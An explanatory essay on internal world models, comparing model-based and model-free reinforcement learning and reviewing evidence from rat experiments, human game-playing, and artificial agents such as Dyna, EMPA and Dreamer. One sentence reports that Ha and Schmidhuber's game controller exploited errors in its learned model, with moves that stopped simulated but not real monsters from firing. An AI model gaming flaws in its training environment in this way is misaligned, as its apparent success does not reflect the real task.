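# Internal World Models as the Basis of Goal-Directed Behaviour in Humans and Artificial Agents

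## Goals, world models, and two kinds of reinforcement learning

A world model is an agent's internal model for predicting how its environment will change, especially in response to its own actions. "Agent" here covers people, animals, robots and computer programs. A driver who slows before an icy bend because she expects the car to slide is using a world model, and so is a chess program that works through the replies to a move before playing it. Many psychologists and neuroscientists think such models enable people to pursue goals, an idea that goes back to experiments on rats in mazes. People who build artificial agents disagree about whether those agents need world models too. Some design the agent around a world model, while others train it only on reward, in which case the trained network may or may not have learned a world model.

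Much of the vocabulary in this argument comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward and punishment which actions to take. Its methods fall into two broad families. In model-based learning, the agent learns how the environment changes and uses that knowledge to calculate the value of its actions. In model-free learning, the agent learns the value of its actions, or a rule for choosing them, directly from reward, without predicting the next state. Neuroscientists have adopted both terms to describe how people and animals choose.

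### The parts of a decision problem

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe a typical reinforcement learning problem as having four parts. A state is the situation the agent is in. An action is something the agent can do there. A transition is a move from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. Utilities, which most of the field calls rewards, are numbers for how good or bad a state is for the agent at that moment. They can depend on the agent's condition. For example, water is worth more to someone who is thirsty.

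The transition function, written P(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. If the state is "at home at eight in the morning" and the action is "walk to the café", the next state might be "at an open café" or "at a closed café", and the function assigns a probability to each. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so if yesterday's weather affects what happens next, the state must include it.

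A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the agent's task and its whole history of observations and actions to a probability for each available action. The history matters because the agent often cannot see the full state of its environment at one moment, a condition called partial observability, and earlier observations help to fill the gap. The right action also depends on the task. A goal-conditioned agent is one whose policy takes a stated goal as an input, so that someone can give it different goals.

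Reward is what the agent gets at one step, while value is the total reward it can expect from that point on. Sitting on a train to the seaside may bring no reward and still have a high value because of the reward expected on arrival. Most of the difficulty in reinforcement learning lies in estimating values, since the agent receives rewards directly but has to work out values.

### Goal-directed behaviour and habit

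In reinforcement learning, an agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, so every agent has a goal by definition. Psychologists mean something narrower by "goal-directed". Dolan and Dayan define behaviour as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action causes and the person or animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because of past repetition or reward, whatever the outcome is now worth. Someone who drives to their old address a week after moving house is acting out of habit. The drive takes skill and used to serve a purpose, but they would not have chosen it if they had been considering where it led.

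Each criterion can be tested. To test whether behaviour depends on the outcome's value, an experimenter makes the outcome worthless, for instance by feeding someone a snack until they can eat no more of it, and then checks whether they still work for it. The experimenter withholds the outcome during this test, because otherwise someone acting from habit could learn from receiving it that it was no longer rewarding, and change their behaviour for that reason alone. To test whether behaviour depends on the action causing the outcome, the experimenter makes the outcome just as available without the action and checks whether the person stops performing it.

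Both criteria concern what behaviour depends on, but don't specify the processes inside the agent that produce this dependence. The two kinds of reinforcement learning are different accounts of those processes.

### Learning from stored values

The best-known model-free method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a number for every pairing of a state with an action, and after each step it adjusts one of those numbers:

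Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the stored value of taking action a in state s, and the arrow means "replace the old value with this one". The agent has just received reward r and reached state s'. The term max Q(s',a') is the highest stored value among the actions a' available in that state. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Everything in the square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent had expected. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error is added to the old value.

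Ideally the agent would compare its expectation with all the reward that eventually follows, but that could mean waiting a very long time. Dolan and Dayan describe a solution in which the agent uses its stored prediction at the next step in place of all the rewards still to come. The agent can then learn from each step, but it is training one estimate on another that may be wrong.

Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, give a simpler version of the rule for cases where nothing further follows the reward. The new value is the old value plus α times the difference between the reward and the old value. They point out that the learner reaches roughly the right value by trial and error, without tracking how likely the reward is or how large it is when it comes. The method is model-free in this sense. In the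 full rule, s' is only the state the agent actually reached, and the calculation doesn't use the states it might have reached instead.

### Computing values from a model

A model-based agent works out the value of an action when it needs it:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a)[r(s') + γV(s')]

The symbol Σ means a sum over every possible next state s'. For each one, the agent adds the reward for arriving there, r(s'), to the discounted value of being there, γV(s'), and multiplies the result by the probability of getting there. V(s') is the best total reward the agent can expect from s' onwards. To find it, the agent can apply the same formula to each action available in s', take the highest result, and continue in this way for as many steps ahead as it chooses.

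Dolan and Dayan picture the calculation as a tree. The current state is the root, and possible actions and their results are the branches. The agent searches the tree for the course of action with the highest total. This is a form of planning, which means choosing an action by comparing the predicted consequences of several courses of action.

The agent has to obtain P and r. In a small problem, it can estimate P by counting. If a café was open on 40 of 50 visits, the estimated probability that it is open is 0.8. The section *Model-Based Methods* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a practical reason for learning both. A physical robot may have many seconds between actions, and Q-learning, which makes one update per action, leaves most of that time idle. A robot that has learned P and r can use that time to recalculate its values.

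### Two cafés

Suppose a person chooses between two cafés each morning. Café A's coffee is worth 10, but the café is open with probability 0.8, and finding it closed is worth 0. Café B is always open and its coffee is worth 6. The outing ends at the café, with no later reward, so the γ terms in both formulas are zero. The value of A is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the value of B is 6, so a person who has learned these values by either method goes to A.

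Then the person hears that A has changed its supplier and now serves coffee worth 0.

A model-based chooser replaces the 10 with a 0 and recalculates. A is now worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0, so the chooser goes to B that same morning, without tasting the new coffee. Berwian and colleagues give a similar case. If a shared acquaintance says a stranger is trustworthy, a person can update their model and trust the stranger immediately, even if they had learned to expect the worst of people.

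For a model-free chooser the news has nowhere to go, because the update rule takes in only rewards the chooser has received. The stored value of A is still 8, so the chooser walks to A and gets a reward of 0. With α = 0.1, the new value is 8 + 0.1 × (0 − 8) = 7.2, which still beats 6. It takes three bad visits before B comes out ahead:

| Bad visits to A so far | Stored value of A | Stored value of B | Model-free choice next | Model-based choice next |
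|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | A | B |
| 1 | 7.2 | 6 | A | B |
| 2 | 6.48 | 6 | A | B |
| 3 | 5.83 | 6 | B | B |

A higher learning rate would shorten the delay. With any α above 0.25, a single bad visit is enough to make the chooser switch to B. But the rule responds the same way to bad coffee and a locked door, since both give a reward of 0, and A is closed one morning in five. A chooser with α = 0.3 would therefore abandon a good café the first time it found the door locked. Even with α = 0.1, three closed mornings in a row would make it switch, and once it has settled on B it gets no further evidence about A. This is why model-free methods normally include some exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries a lower-valued action.

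The delay grows when the decision comes earlier in a chain. Suppose A is a tram ride away, there is nothing else to do at the end of the line, and γ is 1. The person now decides at home between boarding the tram and walking to B. The stored value of boarding depends on the stored value of entering the café, which falls gradually, so the value of boarding falls even more slowly. By the same arithmetic, it takes ten bad trips, rather than three, before the value of boarding drops below 6. A model-based chooser who hears the news at home switches just as fast as before.

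The other mark of goal-directed behaviour, sensitivity to what the action causes, works the same way. If the coffee is still worth 10 but A cuts its hours and is open only half the time, going to A is worth 5. A model-based chooser who learns of the new hours changes P and switches to B. If a model-free chooser kept going to A, its stored value for A would drift from 8 towards 5, taking eleven visits on average to fall below 6.

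The two formulas show why. The model-based one has separate terms for what an action leads to, P, and what the result is worth, r, so either can change without the other. Psychologists test for the same two things. The model-free chooser stores only the number 8, which could equally stand for excellent coffee four days in five or decent coffee every day. This difference is the basis for linking model-based learning with goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning with habit. The link is a hypothesis about mechanism, though, and some intermediate schemes, such as storing a forecast of which states will follow, respond quickly to some changes and slowly to others.

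### What each method costs

Model-based choice is flexible but requires a lot of computation. An agent that plans ten steps ahead with four actions available at each step faces 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or a little over a million, even if every action has a certain outcome. Dolan and Dayan note that these demands soon become unrealistic for people, whose attention and working memory are limited. A model can also require more storage. In a problem with 1,000 states and four actions, a table of stored values has 4,000 entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has 4 million.

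A model can also be wrong. If the news about café A was false, the model-based chooser has given up an outing worth 8 for one worth 6, and will keep doing so every morning until something makes it return to A. The model-free chooser, which doesn't use the news, still goes to A and gets the outing worth 8. When an accurate model is hard to build, stored values can work better because they are based on rewards the agent has actually received.

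Choosing an action from stored values takes little computation, since the agent only looks up a few numbers and takes the highest, but learning those values takes a lot of experience. That may hardly matter for a program playing a simulated game, because it can play millions of times. It matters for robots, Zhu writes, because trial and error in the physical world is slow and can break things, and nobody can reset a real kitchen to exactly its earlier state. With a learned model, a robot can practise in simulation and make fewer real attempts. Whether this practice helps depends on how accurate the model is, especially in situations unlike those in its training data.

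An agent can also use both methods. Berwian and colleagues argue that people do, and that the two can conflict. Their example is someone who has made a mistake at work and expects to be fired for admitting it. In therapy the person reviews the evidence, including a recent offer of promotion, and concludes that dismissal is very unlikely. In model-based terms, they have lowered the probability of one next state, which immediately raises the computed value of admitting the mistake. They may still feel afraid and keep quiet, because the stored value of admitting mistakes was learned under a previous boss who punished them, and it has not changed. On this account, the person is most likely to fall back on the old response when tired or under stress, since planning takes mental effort and looking up a stored value takes very little. Berwian and colleagues say this proposal about how therapy works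 still needs experimental and clinical testing, but it shows how a person could act against a sincere belief.

### Three things called a "world model"

So far "model" has meant a set of transition probabilities and rewards that an agent consults. Researchers use "world model" much more loosely. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. Separating three things clears up much of the confusion.

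One is a representation of the present state. For the person choosing a café, this is knowing where they are, what time it is and which café is which. *Physical AI* (2026) treats this representation as one of two aspects of a world model, the other being prediction. It includes, for instance, a cup's shape and position, and also the fact that the cup holds liquid and spills when tilted. Some researchers consider the representation the main aspect. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes a sense of the term centred on understanding, in which prediction serves mainly as a training signal to give the representation the right structure, from a sense in which the model's whole purpose is to predict future states.

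A next-state predictor takes the present state and a possible action and predicts what would follow, such as "if I walk to A, it will probably be open." A system trained only to continue videos may learn a great deal about how scenes unfold, but Zhu explains that it averages over whatever the people in its training videos happened to do, which limits its use for comparing one action with another. Even a predictor that is always right can be useless for making decisions. Zhu gives the extreme case of a system that turns every situation into the same internal code and then predicts that code.

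In the most demanding sense, a world model is a predictor that the agent uses to choose its actions. An agent can have a predictor without using it, as when someone who knows that the coffee at A is now terrible still queues there on Monday morning out of habit. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a world model, which describes how states change under actions, from a planner, which uses those predictions to choose actions. One reason to separate them is that a bad decision may come from a false prediction, or from a sound prediction combined with the wrong objective or a poor search, and these faults need different remedies. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the form of a machine's representation is a poor guide to what the machine can do with it, because a detailed three-dimensional model of a scene may be inaccurate or may never be used.

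Researchers do not agree on which predictive models count as world models. *Agentic World Modeling* includes video models and forecasting simulators, even though they lack a planner. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires a world model to be useful for decisions, so it would class a predictor whose forecasts serve no further purpose as only a generic predictive model. The same video generator can therefore be a world model under one definition but not the other, even if nobody disagrees about how it works.

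World models also differ in how they arise. An explicit world model is a separate, identifiable part of the agent that someone designed or trained to predict. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge that researchers can recover from an agent's behaviour or internal activity, although nobody built a part to hold it. The three senses are most often confused in claims about implicit models. For example, if a researcher can read the position of every piece from the internal activity of a network that plays a board game, that is good evidence that the network represents the board. It does not show whether the network predicts the position that would follow a move it is considering, or whether any such prediction affects the move it makes. The same confusion can arise when someone denies that an agent needs a world model. An engineer who says that robots can do without one often means a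 planner consulting a simulator, and may readily agree that the robot keeps track of where the cup is.

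## The view that people pursue goals by consulting an internal model

Many psychologists think people choose actions much as the model-based customer chose between the two cafés. On this view, a person with a goal predicts what different actions would lead to, compares the results, and acts on the comparison. The idea is older than reinforcement learning, and much of the best evidence for it comes from rats.

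### A small-scale model in the head

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, began with the fact that thinking lets people predict events. An engineer can work out that a bridge will carry a train without building test bridges and running trains over them. Craik split such thinking into three steps. The engineer translates the situation into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and then applies the result to the world, for instance by building the bridge. The answer is much the same as a physical trial would have given. Craik suggested that patterns of brain activity take the place of the physical bridge in this reasoning.

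For Craik, such a model need not look like the thing it imitates, but it must work in the same way in the respects that interest its user. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys and levers, combines several oscillations into one that closely follows the height of the tide. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested different plans on a small model in a tank because testing them on full-sized ships would have been too expensive. Similarly, an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out several actions in its head, choose the best, and react to a danger before it arrives. In reinforcement learning terms, Craik was describing a transition function and a planner that uses it.

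Craik offered this as a hypothesis. He thought that every model must break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates, and he called the physiological evidence scanty. He accepted that minds might also work in other ways.

The American psychologist Edward Tolman came to a similar idea by watching rats in mazes. Most psychologists of the time explained learning as the strengthening of connections between a stimulus and a response. According to Dolan and Dayan, their favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Tolman argued instead that a rat gradually forms something like a map of the maze and uses it to find its way. He called this a cognitive map in his 1948 paper *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. Psychologists often treat that paper as the moment Tolman gave up behaviourism, the programme of explaining behaviour without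 appeal to inner mental states. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that this reading distorts the paper, and that Tolman was continuing an old argument among behaviourists. If so, he may have meant something more modest by "map" than an inner simulator.

Philip Johnson-Laird, a British psychologist, later applied Craik's idea to language and reasoning. Craik himself thought people reasoned with verbal rules, according to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to Johnson-Laird's theory. In that theory, a person who hears a description builds a mental model of the situation and draws conclusions from it. Someone who hears that the bakery is north of the station and the library is south of it can picture the three in a row and see, without being told, that the bakery is north of the library. If the bakery and the library are both north of the station, two arrangements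 fit the description, and a person who pictures only one may draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The theory therefore predicts more mistakes on problems that require several models. A mental model of this kind represents a situation, and it becomes a world model when the person uses it to predict the effects of a change, for example to work out which way to walk if the road past the station closed.

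### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik put three groups of rats through a difficult maze once a day and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

*Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) explains that if rats learned only from reward, the third group should have shown no improvement until day 11, and should then have improved as gradually as the first group did in its early days. Instead, the third group caught up almost at once and then did slightly better than the rats that had always found food. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure drawn from the original data, shows the two groups level by day 12, after a single rewarded run. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along, which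 psychologists call latent learning, but had no reason to use it until there was food to reach.

The Q-learning rule shows why learning from reward alone has trouble accounting for the rats' behaviour. Suppose every stored value starts at zero. On an unrewarded run, the reward and the next stored value are both 0, so the prediction error is 0 at every turn and ten days of running leave the stored values unchanged. The first meal raises the value of the last turn only. The turn before it gains value on the next run, because it leads to a place that now has some, and so on back towards the start. In a maze with ten turns, it takes ten rewarded runs for the food to affect the value of the first turn, but the rats needed only one rewarded run.

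Some model-free rules are faster, including some that credit every turn of a successful run at once. But if rats learned this way, the group that always found food should have improved just as sharply after its first meal on day 1, and it took many days to reach the same level. The third group must therefore have learned something during its ten unrewarded days.

It's less clear what the rats learned, or that they learned it without any reward. Ormrod notes that both unfed groups made somewhat fewer errors over the days. Perhaps being lifted out of the maze was mildly rewarding. If so, the rats could have acquired a weak preference for the correct turns and then followed it more eagerly once there was food, without using a map. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the claims, repeated in many of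 them, that latent learning proves reward unnecessary and that a cognitive map is the only explanation for it.

### Rats that pressed less for a food that had made them ill

Another drawback of mazes is that a rat may simply approach a place it associates with food, or find its way using a special ability that has little to do with choice in general. Dolan and Dayan explain that later experimenters therefore used levers instead.

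Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the 1981 method was to let rats eat sucrose pellets and then inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Finally, the rats were given the lever again in an extinction test, in which pressing it produced no food.

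The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the controls did. This result is persuasive because the groups differed only in whether the food they now disliked was the one the lever had produced. Both groups had pressed the same lever for the same reward and had acquired an aversion to one of the two foods, and a later check found the two aversions equally strong.

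A stored value for pressing can't explain the difference. The rats became ill away from the lever and received none of the bad food during the test, so they had no chance to revise that value. But a rat that has separately learned that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad can combine the two when it chooses whether to press. The model-based café customer made the same calculation when the coffee became worthless.

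Value can rise in the same way. Dolan and Dayan describe experiments in which thirsty rats with no particular need for salt learned to press a lever for either plain water or a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived the rats of salt, those that had worked for the sodium solution pressed more than the others, even though neither liquid was available. They had evidently learned that the solution contained salt before they needed any.

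In several experiments, however, Balleine, Dickinson and their co-workers found that a single bout of illness after drinking sucrose did not by itself make rats press the lever less. The rats first had to taste the sucrose again and find it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla, another psychologist, later found that rats pressed less even without a second taste.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the answer lay in how close an action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a set order, which was reversed for half the rats. Illness straight after a session with sucrose reduced the second action in the next day's test but left the first unchanged. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but not the second. The researchers concluded that actions immediately before the food respond to a more automatic kind of learning,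 while earlier actions depend on the food's value as the animal has experienced it.

This complicates the comparison with a model-based chooser, who would value every action that led to the spoiled outcome less as soon as the outcome lost value. For the earlier action, the rats seem to combine a stored link from action to outcome with a value for the outcome that they update by tasting it. A person who hears that a food is contaminated can update its value without tasting it.

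Sensitivity to devaluation can also disappear with practice. Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed less for a food they no longer wanted, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) cites a long series of replications. The usual explanation is that planning guides the action at first, and control then passes to a habit, which requires less computation. Dolan and Dayan report that habits form most readily when there is one action, one outcome, and a schedule that makes food available only after a certain time. On such a schedule, pressing faster earns little more.

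Long training doesn't always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats pressed a lever for alcohol over at least 100 sessions. They still pressed less after being given alcohol than after being given sucrose, although individual rats varied and some became less sensitive over time.

Lesion studies suggest that habits form alongside knowledge of outcomes without erasing it. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still respond to devaluation after extended training. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum instead makes habits appear early. The view is therefore defensible if it claims only that animals can choose by consulting what they know about outcomes, and that they may stop doing so with enough practice.

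### What a model would add in people

People pursue goals far more distant than a pellet. Someone may save for a house they have never seen or train for a job that doesn't exist yet. Nothing in front of them could trigger these actions the way a lever might trigger a press, so the natural explanation is that they represent the future state and work out how to bring it about. Dolan and Dayan note that people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, have profound difficulty imagining possible future situations, which gives this explanation some support.

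People also commit themselves in advance. The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that plans do more than record current preferences. Someone who decides in March to attend a wedding in June doesn't reconsider the decision each morning. The decision rules out a holiday that week and requires them to work out how to get there. They can leave the details open at first but must settle them in time. Their plans also have to be consistent with one another and with their beliefs.

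The basic model-based calculation leaves this out, since it works out the best action afresh at every step. Bratman argues that people don't do that because their time and attention are limited. Deciding some steps in advance can leave far fewer options to consider. For an agent choosing among four actions at each of ten steps, fixing two of the steps cuts the number of possible sequences from about a million to about 65,000. Bratman's theory concerns intentions and doesn't commit him to any particular mechanism in the brain, but a person can hardly check whether two plans are compatible without some way of predicting what each will involve.

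Third, a model would explain how people take on new tasks with little practice. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) discusses Frostbite, an Atari video game. DQN, a neural network that learned Atari games by a model-free method, can choose its moves in such a game quickly. But Lake and colleagues conjecture that a competent human player could switch to a new aim, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, with little or no further learning. A model of the game would make this possible because the player could combine the same knowledge of how the game works with a new reward.

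They add that it is "hard to imagine" another way of doing it. This is a weak point in the argument, because being unable to imagine alternatives doesn't rule them out. A goal-conditioned policy also accepts new goals as input, and one that had practised enough different goals might cope with an unfamiliar one. The argument is stronger when the person has had almost no practice of any kind.

### Ninety unfamiliar games

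In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) studied this situation with 300 people and 90 simple video games. Each person played six games of four to six levels each. The experimenters told players which keys to use but left them to discover the rules. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours changed from player to player, so nobody could guess from an object's appearance that it was a key or a monster. People typically learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred actions.

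Tsividis and colleagues then built a program, EMPA, to learn in the way they think people do. EMPA's knowledge of a game takes the form of a theory with three parts: what kinds of object there are and how they move, what happens when two kinds touch, and what counts as winning or losing. With just ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories. EMPA ranks them by Bayes' rule:

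P(theory | observations) ∝ P(observations | theory) × P(theory)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A theory gains probability when it makes the observed events likely. If the player touches a red block and the block vanishes, theories in which red blocks disappear become more probable relative to theories in which they get pushed. EMPA treats all theories as equally probable at the start, so its advantage comes from which theories it can consider. For example, it considers only theories in which the world consists of objects that affect one another only by contact.

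EMPA uses its most probable theory to simulate possible futures and searches them for a sequence of actions that wins. It also plans in order to learn. If it has never observed a blue block touching a green one, it may plan a long series of moves just to make them touch. To keep the search manageable, it breaks a distant goal into sub-goals and rewards progress toward each.

The measure of success was learning efficiency, which is the fraction of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who takes 250,000 steps to finish two levels out of five scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, which is about 1,600 times lower. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. Tsividis and colleagues also tested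 DDQN, a model-free successor to DQN from the mid-2010s:

| How much less efficient than people DDQN was | Number of games, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| More than 100 times | 67 |
| More than 1,000 times | 45 |
| More than 10,000 times | 22 |

People's behaviour within the games also resembled EMPA's more than DDQN's. People went straight to objects they hadn't yet tried, and after learning that one was deadly they seldom touched it again. DDQN typically ran into deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them. In a game about catching butterflies, it won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but never won the fifth within a million steps, because the policy it had learned failed when the layout of the obstacles changed slightly. People and EMPA had no trouble with the change.

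These numbers don't isolate the effect of having a model. DDQN starts with no knowledge of objects and spends its first thousand steps or more acting at random, by which time most people have finished the game. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't regard DDQN as a serious account of human learning. Their comparison of different versions of EMPA is more informative. When they replaced its purposeful exploration with random exploration, or removed parts of its planner, it failed about as many games as DDQN did, which suggests that a good model was of little use without good exploration and search.

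EMPA also had help that the real world doesn't provide. It received a complete list of the objects and their positions, whereas a person has to pick them out on a screen. The games were written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its theories, so there was always a correct theory for it to find. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work when the language matches the environment less closely. They also suggest, but didn't test, that people can use what they learn for quite different goals, as when a child tries to lose as fast as possible.

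### From "as if" to "has a model"

All these experiments infer an internal model from behaviour. The people played much as a theory-building program did, but two systems can produce similar behaviour by different means. In principle, a long enough list of stored responses could reproduce any finite record of behaviour without predicting anything.

The best reply is that the rats in the devaluation test responded to a change that came after training, which a list of responses learned from past reward could not reflect. New tasks provide similar evidence, since a player who has never seen a game can't have stored the right moves for it, although they may bring general habits from other games. These tests therefore rule out the simplest alternatives, in which the agent repeats whatever was rewarded before.

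These results don't show that the agent has a model as rich as the one Craik described. According to Dickinson and Pérez in *Actions and Habits*, a goal-directed action needs a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. The rats in the 1981 experiment would have needed only one such belief, that pressing the lever produces pellets. That is a very small model, with a single step and no need for a search. An animal with a stored forecast of which outcomes tend to follow could also respond to a change in their value without simulating each step.

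Evidence of a larger internal model would have to come from choices that combine several pieces of knowledge in a new way. Tolman and two colleagues looked for such choices in a 1946 experiment, described by Ormrod, in which rats learned a roundabout route to food and then found it blocked, with 18 other alleys to choose from. If the rats had only learned to run down a particular alley, they should have picked one next to it. Few did, and the most common choice by far was an alley that led roughly towards the food. But a rat could also have chosen that alley by heading for a familiar landmark, or by keeping track of how far and in which direction it had walked. Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave much less clear results.

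Researchers have also looked for the planning itself. Rats at a junction sometimes hesitate and look back and forth between the options. Dolan and Dayan report that rats that do this more are better learners, that the behaviour fades as they master a maze, and that damage to the hippocampus abolishes it. Place cells in the hippocampus are active when the animal is in a particular location, but at a junction they can become active in a pattern consistent with the rat internally exploring the paths ahead. This looks much like Craik's trial of alternatives, though the recordings alone don't show that the rat's choice depends on it.

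*Brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2026) argues that the neocortex and the cerebellum, which together hold more than 99% of the cells in the human brain, both learn world models by correcting their own prediction errors. It draws partly on the older idea that the cerebellum predicts what a movement will feel like, which makes up for the delay before feedback arrives from the body. Such a prediction helps someone adjust their reach for a cup while their hand is still moving. Experiments on people's choices are needed to determine whether they also use predictions to decide what to reach for.

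## The view that artificial agents should be built around an explicit world model

If people reach goals with the help of an internal model, engineers have a reason to give artificial agents one too. Proponents want the agent to have an explicit world model and to use it in one of two ways. It can plan when it has to choose, as the model-based café customer did, or it can practise in advance on experience the model generates and then act from the resulting policy without looking ahead.

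### Practising on generated experience

In 1991, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton described Dyna, a design for an agent that learns from simulated steps as well as real ones. After each real step, the agent updates its stored values with a rule such as Q-learning and records what the step led to, which gives it a simple model. Between real steps, it picks a situation and an action it has already tried there, looks up what followed, and applies the same rule as if the step had just happened again.

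In the ten-turn maze, a Q-learning agent needed ten rewarded runs before the food affected the value of the first turn. A Dyna agent could need only one, because it could then update the other nine turns using nine generated steps, taken in order from the food back towards the start. Such an agent could improve as suddenly as Tolman and Honzik's rats did.

A table of remembered steps is little use to an agent with a camera, because the agent almost never receives the same image twice. Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?* traces the modern solution to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their agent had one neural network that compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, another that predicted the next list, and a very small controller that chose actions. In one task, dodging fireballs in the game Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber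 trained the controller entirely inside the predictions, and it then worked in the real game. The controller sometimes exploited errors in the predictions, using movements that stopped the predicted monsters from firing but didn't stop the real ones.

### How a Dreamer agent learns

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the idea into a series of agents called Dreamer. Suppose one of these agents is learning a video game from the images on the screen.

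The agent first uses a network called an encoder to compress each image into a latent state, z, which is a much shorter list of numbers. During training, a second network has to redraw the image from z, so z must preserve most of what is on the screen. A single image may leave out something important, such as a monster behind the player, so the agent also keeps a memory of earlier images.

Next, a network learns from recordings of play to predict which latent state and reward will follow from the current latent state and an action. This network is a learned version of the transition and reward functions, and it can run without generating images.

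The agent then generates imagined trajectories, each starting from a recorded situation. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and this repeats for a limited number of steps.

To learn from these trajectories, the agent needs to know whether each action turned out better than expected. A network called the critic estimates the value of each latent state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the figure to compare it with:

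V(t) = r(t) + γ[(1 − λ)v(t+1) + λV(t+1)]

Here r(t) is the predicted reward and v(t+1) is the critic's estimate for the next state. V(t+1) is the same calculation made one step later, so it includes rewards from later in the trajectory. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is the weight on V(t+1), and the critic's estimate gets the remaining 1 − λ. Suppose λ is 0.95, γ is 1, and an imagined step brings no reward. If the critic's estimate for the next state is 4 and V(t+1) is 10, then V(t) is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.7. If the critic's estimate for the present state was only 5, the result is 4.7 higher than expected, and training makes the policy more likely to choose that action.

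Finally, the agent plays the real game with its improved policy, adds the new recordings to the old ones, and repeats the cycle. The new recordings matter because a better policy reaches parts of the game the model has never had to predict.

A trained Dreamer policy doesn't look ahead when choosing actions. If the coffee at café A went bad, a Dreamer agent would have to correct its predicted rewards and retrain its policy before its behaviour changed, although it could do all of that retraining using its world model, without returning to the café.

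The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without examples of human play. Every copy found them within 100 million steps. The researchers blocked different learning signals in turn and found that the agent depended mainly on the signal from its world model, which taught it about the game in general, and less on the signals from reward and value.

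### Diamonds from recordings alone

Robots can't practically learn through 100 million steps of trial and error. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore gave their agent, Dreamer 4, a harder version of the task. It had to learn to collect diamonds using 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

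Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the recorded video. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they had completed each of 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, it practised within its own predictions of the game, with a penalty for playing too differently from people.

The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new Minecraft world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. An earlier OpenAI agent, which had learned by imitating 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, got no further than making sticks, which it did in 53% of episodes. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on images and text, did better. It learned by imitating the same recordings Dreamer 4 used, and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

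Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4 before its imagined practice, when it could only imitate. This comparison is more useful because the two versions share the same world model and recordings. Practice raised success rates and made the agent faster, and it helped most with the hardest items. Even the imitation-only version did better than the agent that started from Gemma 3, so learning to predict video had also given it a better representation of the game.

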